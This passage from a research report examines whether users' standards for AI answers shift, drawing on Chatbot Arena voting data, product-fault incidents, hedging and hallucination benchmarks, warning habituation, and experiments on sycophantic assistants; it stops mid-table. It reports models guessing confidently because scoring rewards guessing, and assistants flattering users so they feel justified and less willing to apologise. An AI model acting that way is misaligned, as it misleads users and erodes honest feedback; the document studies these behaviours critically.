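Harder questions are probably the most serious alternative explanation, because people do learn to ask more of AI. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis by the site's later operators, found a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding prompts by mid-2025. Some of that increase may come from a new AI labelling model, which recognised a larger share of the hard prompts than the old one. Chen and colleagues used data in which a single AI model had labelled every prompt by the same criteria, and adjusting for the labels barely changed the trend.

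Prompts with the same labels for features such as "complexity" can still differ a great deal in difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculated that the trend would vanish only if hidden features of prompts biased it as strongly as the recorded ones do, and all features together explained 23% of the variation in votes within pairs. The recorded features explain about 2%. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could account for part of it.

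Changed settings are harder to rule out. A company can keep a model fixed and still change its hidden instructions or the maximum length of its answers. Chen and colleagues treated a change in answer length as a possible sign of this, and only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed their test for stable length. The length of answers from gpt-4-0613 hardly changed, but answers from Llama 3 70B, a model with published weights, grew by about 6% a month. Pairs of stable models still showed a clear but smaller rise. Changed settings may explain some of the difference, or it may come from the particular models and months that these pairs cover.

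The website's code allowed a fairly direct test of the third possibility, that new layouts made people harsher. The site's developers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, eleven times substantially. If the layout were responsible, rejections should have jumped when a new one appeared. Around the eleven large changes, rejections moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as around 36 comparison dates with no major change.

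### Removing the shared drift

If voters had become harsher in general, rejections should have risen by a similar amount for every model. Chen and colleagues tested this on the eighteen fixed models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in rejections using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.

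Suppose rejections of one model's pairs rose from 12% in January to 18% in April, while rejections of pairs without it rose by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the model's 6-point rise leaves 1 point to be explained by something specific to that model. The correction is estimated only from pairs without the model, so it can't remove the model's rise just by fitting the model's own votes.

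Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models showed a statistically clear rise in rejections, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse. After the correction, the average trend was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a clear upward trend, and one had a clear downward trend.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies had separately degraded their models, but much weaker evidence about the shared cause. Harder prompts would also affect many models at once, and the subtraction would remove their effect too. The conclusion that the voters themselves changed therefore still depends on the tests of prompts and page design.

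### From Arena voters to everyday users

Over time, people on Chatbot Arena had more experience with AI and demanded more of it. This counts against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people accept worse answers. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that long exposure to poor answers lowers people's standards, because the models on the site were improving.

The votes also do not prove that better models caused the change. The average rating of the site's models rose at an almost constant rate, so Chen and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. For example, publicity about AI may have raised users' expectations, or people may have learned to recognise typical mistakes.

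The records also don't show why voters rejected an answer, because they contain no prompts or answers. A rejection could mean that the answer got a fact wrong, left one out, or included too many disclaimers. Outright refusals can't be the main reason for the rise in rejections, since the rise was almost as large without them. But voters could have become much stricter about accuracy while getting used to hedging. In 2025, LMArena released the full text of 140,000 conversations, which researchers could search for reasons. However, these conversations cover only about three months, which is a short time for observing changes in users' standards.

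Arena voters also differ from most users. They chose to spend time comparing models, always saw two answers, and could reject both with one click. Someone who depends on a single assistant must write a follow-up, look elsewhere or do without, so they may put up with an answer they would have rejected on Arena. The votes are therefore better evidence of what people will rate as bad than of what they will accept in everyday use.

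The voter records are also imperfect because they identify each voter by a scrambled form of a network address. Several people in one office can look like one voter, and one person who votes at home and at work can look like two. Some of the apparent change within voters could therefore be one person replacing another on the same network. This is hard to rule out because the newcomers' first votes were harsher, so a newcomer on an old address would make that address's record look harsher over time.

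The study's data end in August 2024. In later contests between the top 25 models, voters rejected both answers less often, according to *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk by Gostev (2026) about Arena's data. The share was roughly 17% to 20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and to about 9% by early 2026.

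Voters may still have become harder to please. The top 25 models of 2026 are much better than those of 2024, so the models could have improved faster than voters raised their demands. Gostev believes that expectations did shift, and that this explains why rejections sometimes rose in categories of expert questions even though the models had not got worse. Without fixed pairs, nobody can tell from these figures how far expectations shifted. The figures do show that harsher voting cancelled out the whole benefit of better models only temporarily, in 2023 and 2024.

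### When the service did change

Rising demands can't explain every complaint, because companies also change their products, often without renaming them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT subscribers received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while users of the company's coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July version under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

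Faults can also degrade a model without anyone intending a change. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) noted that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded, but reported that a faulty software update had worsened some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic later traced problems with Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that these problems had at first looked like normal variation.

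A larger dispute followed in spring 2026, when heavy users of Claude found it worse at following instructions and more prone to shortcuts and mistakes (Fortune, 2026). Many suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes speculation that the company wanted to save money or computing power. Anthropic said that it had changed a default setting but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

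In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company then identified three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, and related products:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make answers faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
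- On April 16 it told the model to keep most final answers to 100 words or fewer. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

Users had noticed real faults in the product before Anthropic could confirm them. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it had trouble telling the reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. A provider that dismissed such complaints as rising expectations would have missed all three faults.

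But not all the evidence users shared fits these faults. VentureBeat describes a widely shared post of April 12 in which the testing group BridgeMind reported that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on its benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. By that date Anthropic had undone the first two changes and had not yet made the third. Anthropic also says that none of the three changes affected developers who used the model directly through its programming interface. The faults could still have contributed to the drop if BridgeMind ran its test earlier and through Claude Code. Otherwise the drop had another cause, perhaps a difference between the two test runs.

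A sudden wave of complaints about one product suggests a fault, while a slow rise across many products suggests that users have become harder to satisfy. This rule isn't reliable, because voters' demands can apparently rise suddenly too. When OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared on Chatbot Arena in May 2024, rejections of unchanged pairs jumped by 5 points, although they had fallen slightly a month earlier when another new leading model arrived.

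Users who complain may also differ from those who don't. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, it added a startup notice and a visible control to let users raise it again. Most kept the lower default. Some may have preferred faster answers, and others may not have noticed a difference or may not have thought it worth changing a setting. Anthropic had to rely on complaints to decide what to do about the default, and most users' behaviour gave little sign that anything was wrong.

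## What hedges and disclaimers do to acceptance

The claim's premise that assistants often hedge is only partly true, because many leading models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. When people see a hedge or a warning, they tend to become slightly more doubtful. Repeated warnings can lose this effect, but mainly because people stop noticing them, rather than because they come to think a vague answer is good enough.

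### How often assistants hedge

In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how language models express doubt, reports that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if all those hedges came with wrong answers, ChatGPT stated almost nine in ten of its errors without a hedge.

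More recent figures come from a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports a "hallucination rate", which leaves out the questions a model gets right and asks how often it answered wrongly on the rest:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly answered} + \text{not attempted}}$$

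The autumn 2026 rates differ greatly between models. The figures for OpenAI's two models come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 14% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

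A model with a high rate can still be right most of the time. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22 questions in 100 wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 36 that it declined or only partly answered. Someone using Carbon would go without a full answer more than three times as often, but would be misled about a quarter as often. Few people had used Carbon by late October, when Google was still offering it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

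Models were already guessing often when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the hallucination rate at 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so these rates are not directly comparable with the newer ones. One likely reason models guess so much is that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Developers who tune a model for high scores therefore encourage it to guess.

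The hallucination rate doesn't measure hedging, because a model that answers "probably 1987" has still guessed. Factual recall is also only a small part of what people ask for. In everyday conversations, cautious wording seems to be much more common. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched chat records for phrases that express uncertainty and found at least one in 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's assistant. However, their software flagged any answer that contained a phrase such as "may be", and when a person checked about twenty of the flagged answers, more than a quarter expressed no uncertainty. Refusals made up 0.6% of the answers in their main sample, but that sample required a checkable claim and so probably left out most outright refusals.

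The claim's first premise therefore holds for hedging only with some models and some kinds of question. Models also differ in how often they omit key facts. GPT-6.2 Sol, which has a hallucination rate of 55%, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about computer code. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to more frequent omissions. People who used such a model for months would get used to confident, incomplete answers, and any change in their standards would have little to do with hedging.

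### Informative and empty hedges

A hedge is useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Imagine two assistants that each answer 100 questions, get 80 right and hedge on 20.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 20 hedged answers | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong among the 80 plain answers | 8 | 16 |
| Errors a user finds by checking only hedged answers | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

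Suppose one assistant is wrong in 60% of the answers it hedges and 10% of those it doesn't. Its hedges help users decide which answers to check. If another assistant is wrong 20% of the time whether or not it hedges, its users might as well pick answers to check at random. An assistant that hedged on every answer would be no more helpful. Users who learn to ignore such hedges have correctly noticed that they are uninformative, and have not lowered their standards.

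Current models are not very good at producing informative hedges. Ulmer and colleagues analysed answers from five commercial models and found that how often the models expressed uncertainty depended strongly on the topic and the preceding conversation. In some tests, expressions of doubt tracked errors perfectly, but in others the models sounded more confident when they were wrong.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested a simpler skill, describing in words how uncertain a forecast is. They gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods or cancer, each consisting of 100 estimates of the event's probability. The more scattered the estimates, the more uncertain the forecast. The models had to describe each forecast with one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". They usually gave the same forecast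 the same phrase each time, but the phrases were a poor guide to how uncertain the forecasts were. Supplying summary figures, so that the models did not have to work out the spread themselves, did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, though OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 was among them. The models also saw only one forecast at a time, which made the task harder because they had no others to compare it with.

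Even a well-chosen hedge can mislead, because people read the same word differently. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, averaging 42%. They also took it to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even if both were equally common.

Users can accept an informative hedge without lowering their standards. When a tenant asks about the fee for leaving early and the assistant hasn't seen the contract, "I can't be sure without the contract" belongs in a good answer. A made-up figure would be worse, however direct it sounded. But if the tenant has pasted in the whole contract, the assistant should not just reply that fees vary, and a user who used to object to that reply and now accepts it is settling for less. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know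 what the assistant could have found out, and they can't learn that by counting hedging phrases.

### Experiments with doubt and disclaimers

Research on how people judge one another gives some reason to expect that hedging preserves trust. According to studies cited by Ulmer and colleagues, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged holds up better.

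An early large experiment found that hedges can make people less likely to accept AI answers, depending on the wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of the wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically reliable.

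A newer experiment, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings about AI in general instead of hedges in particular answers. It randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. Four groups first read cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example of a bad reply to a health question. After each card, participants rated the risk's importance and said whether they had already known about it. Two of the four groups read about health-specific risks, and two about general ones. Within each pair, one group also read an explanation of why language models make such errors. The fifth group read no cards.

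All 500 participants then looked at the same five conversations, in which ChatGPT answered questions about topics such as prediabetes, arthritis and loneliness. The fifth group also saw the familiar notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in AI for health information on eleven items, including whether they would act on its advice.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the group that saw only the notice and 2.73 in the group that read the cards. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation, moderate for an intervention of this kind. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear further effect. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. Participants preferred AI for emotional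 companionship whether or not they had read the warnings.

The warning cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.97 on a five-point scale without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who understood language models better reported more confidence if they had read the cards, while those who understood the models less mainly lost trust. A warning can apparently make people more suspicious without helping them decide which answers to doubt.

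Zhou and colleagues measured trust rather than what people require of an answer, so their result doesn't establish that disclaimers keep users' standards high. Lower trust could lead users to check more carefully, or to predict worse answers and so accept an incomplete one, as Amir did in the first section. The experiment cannot show which of these happens, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. It also lasted about 24 minutes on average, and the cards required far more attention than the notice that people normally see. Everyone in the comparison group saw that notice, so the results cannot show whether the notice itself had any effect.

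Some researchers worry that disclaimers backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a survey in which 52 people read short passages of advice on finance, health and AI. The passages came with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted each passage and how much the disclaimer influenced them. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence.

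That reaction is believable and fits the research on hedging between people, but the results give little support to the idea that disclaimers create overconfidence. The disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect on its reported influence. Todkar suggests that users have learned to overlook banners, partly because the influence rating for passages about AI was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, but a difference of 0.01 is far too small to show this. The question also evidently did not measure what it was supposed to, since people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence above the middle of the scale.

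### Getting used to warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. Researchers who design warnings usually distinguish noticing a warning, understanding it and acting on it. Habituation affects noticing, so people can know exactly what a warning means and agree with it, yet no longer look at it.

Software security offers some of the best evidence, because computers show people the same warnings over and over. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how participants responded to repeated security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell over the week, though it partly recovered between days, when participants saw no warnings. The decline was much smaller when a warning's appearance changed each time it was shown.

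The researchers then tested whether the loss of attention mattered outside the laboratory. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less and less. Participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance also became less careful, but much more slowly, and they kept most of their caution to the end.

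The standard chatbot notice has the features that encourage habituation. It uses the same words in the same place whatever the question, and the user does not have to respond to it. Hedges inside an answer are probably harder to ignore, since their wording and position vary and the user has to read the sentence anyway. A stock phrase such as "consult a professional" at the end of every reply is more like the standard notice.

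Habituation to hedges would have different effects from a falling standard for directness. A tenant who has stopped noticing hedges might read "the fee is probably one month's rent" as "the fee is one month's rent" and budget for it. This tenant accepts the answer because it seems direct, and may still dislike vagueness as much as ever. Because only perceived quality moves a user's reference point, hedges the user no longer notices cannot make vague answers seem normal. To that extent, habituation helps preserve the standard for directness, but users scrutinize answers less.

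If users have stopped noticing hedges, using fewer of them, and only where the doubt is real, should restore some attention. The overnight recovery in the experiment suggests that part of it could return quickly. Users who have come to regard vague answers as good would need a different remedy, because they would still notice the hedges but see nothing wrong with them.

### How users reply to hedged answers

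Chat records show how people respond to hedges when no researcher has chosen the questions. Biswas and Lin collected 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a set of conversations that users had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and from WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations collected with users' consent.

An AI model classified the users' messages as checking the answer (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), challenging it (disputing it or proposing a different one), or accepting it (carrying on without doing either). In 368,644 pairs of answers and messages, the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and accepted the other 71.3%.

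Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without particular features, adjusting for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation. The ratios below show how much more often users checked or challenged an answer, relative to accepting it, when it had the feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Strong expression of confidence | 0.96 (not clearly different from 1) | 1.08 |
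| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal of part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Users checked hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones, and partial refusals much more often, perhaps because they could see what a partial refusal left out. If 20 users checked a plain answer for every 100 who accepted it, a ratio of 1.10 would mean 22 checks of a hedged answer, and a ratio of 1.83 would mean about 37 checks of a partial refusal. The association with hedges was strongest in conversations about writing, where a hedge went with about one extra check per hundred replies.

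The pattern also varied with the task. In technical help, users checked hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones but challenged them less often, with a ratio of 0.86. A programmer told that an error "may be" due to an outdated library has a reason to ask how to confirm it, and less to argue with. When users sought information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was almost three times as high with partial refusals. For practical guidance, hedges had no clear association with either response.

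These ratios don't show that the wording caused the reply. Assistants may hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, and users may question answers to such questions however they are worded. A worried user might both prompt more disclaimers and ask for more reassurance. The adjustments for topic are too broad to remove such differences. Many of the answers counted as hedged were not, which could also hide a stronger association. The features of an answer predicted poorly what the user would do next, and the topic, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted it somewhat better.

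Scepticism was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. A user who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this gap reflected differences between conversations. Within a single conversation of at least five exchanges, the gap was close to zero, and in conversations of ten or more it was about 4 points. So there is little sign that questioning an assistant once, by itself, makes people much more or less demanding a few minutes later. Because the analysis follows conversations rather than people, it cannot show how the same user changes over months.

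The acceptance rate of 71.3% does not measure the share of answers that satisfied people. The records include only answers that users replied to, so they omit people who took the answer and left, and people who gave up. Some who replied may have checked the facts elsewhere. The label "accepting" also does not mean that the user thought the answer was complete. If the tenant replied, "Thanks, and what's the deadline for claiming the deposit?", this would probably count as acceptance, because it does not question anything the assistant wrote. Yet the tenant would stop making such requests if their standard for completeness fell.

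## What agreeable answers do to the demand for directness

Unwarranted agreement is usually harder to notice than a hedge because it often reads like a plain answer. If a tenant has moved out without notice and the assistant replies "You were right to leave", the reply is direct but wrong. In a three-week randomised experiment, people who discussed personal problems with an agreeable assistant were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who used a neutral one. They seem to have begun to demand more understanding. People who read agreeable answers for months might also come to want less frankness from everyone, but the experiment did not measure whether participants became less tolerant of disagreement.

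### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies of 3,075 people in the United States. The researchers built three assistants from the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which predates the update withdrawn in 2025 for excessive flattery. The sycophantic assistant supported whatever view the user expressed. The neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass over each reply removed any remaining approval. The challenging one questioned the user's reasoning and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone.

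The main study randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of these assistants or to none. Those with an assistant were asked to hold twelve conversations over three weeks, choosing from sixteen personal topics. The researchers designed the topics so that agreement could do harm, since in each one the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

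The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) | 0.20 |
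| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to admit one may be wrong) | No clear difference | 0.01 |

These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.20 means a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The satisfaction result is the less secure of the two because the researchers registered it in advance as exploratory. It also compares two groups of AI users, so satisfaction may have risen in the neutral group rather than fallen in the sycophantic one.

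If the difference is real, a higher reference point is a good explanation for it. People in the two groups felt about equally understood by the people around them. But those with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by other people, while the gap was only 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic assistant. The sycophantic group was apparently comparing friends and family with an assistant that made them feel almost as understood. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The analysis can't prove that the gap was the cause, since the researchers did not vary it separately.

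Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that an assistant siding with the user in every quarrel might turn the user against the other person. In an experiment with another 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, though twelve such conversations still might.

### Early changes and slow ones

The shift in advice-seeking appeared early in the three weeks and then persisted. This pattern would appear if users' expectations changed within a few conversations and then settled, but also if users simply liked a supportive assistant and their standards never changed. The result gives little support to the idea that standards keep slipping as exposure continues.

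The rating of how understood people felt did keep rising over the sessions, more with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The assistants had not got to know them, because they kept no memory between conversations. Perhaps people learned to explain themselves better or became more open. Under a simple adaptation-level account, people should have got used to repeated affirmation and been less impressed by it each time. Either twelve conversations were too few for that, or people don't adapt to affirmation as they do to weights.

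Multiplying these results would not give a reliable estimate for a year of use, because the effects could grow, level off or fade once the novelty wears off. Ordinary users probably discuss doubtful personal decisions less often than the participants did, which would weaken the effects. But many now have assistants that remember past conversations, which could strengthen the effects. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use AI. That is true if the effects last, but three weeks of data can't show whether they do.

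A slightly longer experiment also found a move towards AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The researchers assigned conversation topics at random, and the preference for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people given personal topics but barely changed among those given impersonal ones. Familiarity with the assistant was therefore not enough to shift people's preferences towards AI.

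People whose assistant validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end. This evidence is weaker, because someone who shares more feelings gives the assistant more to validate. In an earlier five-week study, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to use a commercial assistant for social and emotional purposes (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025). The participants grew more attached to it and more comfortable asking it for personal help. Both studies are about whom people turn to, and someone can turn to an assistant more often without demanding less of its answers.

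### Being understood and being told plainly

When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support mattered to them, respondents valued care and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close than from an AI system. They valued practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher on care and recognition, the support the first group valued more from someone close, but not on practical advice.

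In the next study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, talked to one of the two assistants about a problem, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26). The second result may matter more for directness, because someone who considers the matter closed won't hear the objection a friend would have raised, even if they are willing to listen to it.

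Predictions about how a conversation will go can be too gloomy. In a study by Shi and colleagues, people shared an emotional experience with a human stranger for five minutes and found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected. If friends are also easier to talk to than people fear, one conversation might correct the prediction, but not for users who skip it because they expect it to be hard work.

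None of these measures covers how much disagreement people will tolerate, and a person's standard for frankness can change independently of their standard for being understood. To use invented numbers, suppose Elena wants a friend to score at least 6 out of 10 for understanding and 7 for frankness. After months with an agreeable assistant, her standards might change in either of two ways.

| Elena's standards | Understanding wanted | Frankness wanted | A blunt friend (understanding 6, frankness 7) | A gentle friend (understanding 8, frankness 5) |
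|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 7 | Good enough | Too evasive |
| After, if only one standard moves | 8 | 7 | Not understanding enough | Too evasive |
| After, if both standards move | 8 | 5 | Not understanding enough | Good enough |

Elena becomes dissatisfied with her blunt friend in both cases, so we can't tell from a drop in social satisfaction whether she now wants less frankness, but we could tell from her opinion of the gentle friend. A friend who scored 8 for understanding and 7 for frankness would please her throughout, because a friend can be sympathetic without hiding the truth.

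Users may also keep their demand for frankness and wrongly believe that the assistant meets it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports experiments on political attitudes in which people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Users with this mistaken belief would resemble Carlos in the first section, who missed the gap in his answer. They could insist on an honest opinion every time and be content with flattery, so asking them whether they value honesty would not reveal the problem.

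### A preference that needs no exposure

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with each of the three assistants, under neutral labels and in random order. Asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

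Frankness can also make users like an assistant somewhat less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss public policy with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two were told to be more agreeable than usual. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

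People nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version lowest. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Its instructions may have made it sound colder as well as franker, so the ratings don't prove that people objected to the disagreement itself. The two extra-agreeable versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. Naveed and Fain contrast these reactions with an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI.

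People in both experiments reacted this way within a single session. Long-term users' preference for agreement is therefore poor evidence that their standards have fallen, because many of them would have preferred it on the first day. To show that standards fell, researchers would need to find that people who once welcomed a frank answer later objected to an equally frank one.

### One conversation about a quarrel

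A single conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half.

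Afterwards, people who had been told they were justified rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies better and were 13% more willing to use the same assistant for similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger among 804 other people who had earlier imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read one reply about it.

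The version published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) adds an experiment in which the same replies seemed to come from either a person or an AI. People trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but sycophantic replies swayed their judgement just as much. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

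Participants' willingness to return does not necessarily mean their standards were lower, because each of them met only one kind of reply and had nothing to compare it with. Those who liked their replies less had just heard an AI condemn their behaviour, and many people would avoid hearing that again even if they valued honesty. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant, explaining that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Their results therefore show a difference between approval and disapproval, but not how much of it came from each. People who had talked to no one might have felt just as justified as those who heard approval.

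### Making allowance for flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who received no advice. About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, on matters such as investing, sharing money with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either immediately or after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

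The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. If people had taken its answers at face value, the gap should have widened, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted. The assistant also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

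With the extra-sycophantic assistant, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and almost none of the narrowing between the two sides remained, though they ended up no further apart than they would have been without any advice. People found this assistant very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. A simplified version of their idea shows how this could work. Two people are deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. One leans towards $2 and the other towards $1. The assistant's honest view is $1.50, but it shifts its advice towards whatever each user is leaning to. Both users subtract the shift they expect, then move halfway from their original leaning to the figure that remains. The gap between their final choices is

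$$\text{new gap} = (1 - w)\,G + 2w\,(b - e)$$

where *G* is the original gap ($1), *w* is the weight they give the advice (one half), *b* is the actual shift and *e* is the shift they expect.

| Actual shift | Expected shift | Final choices | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
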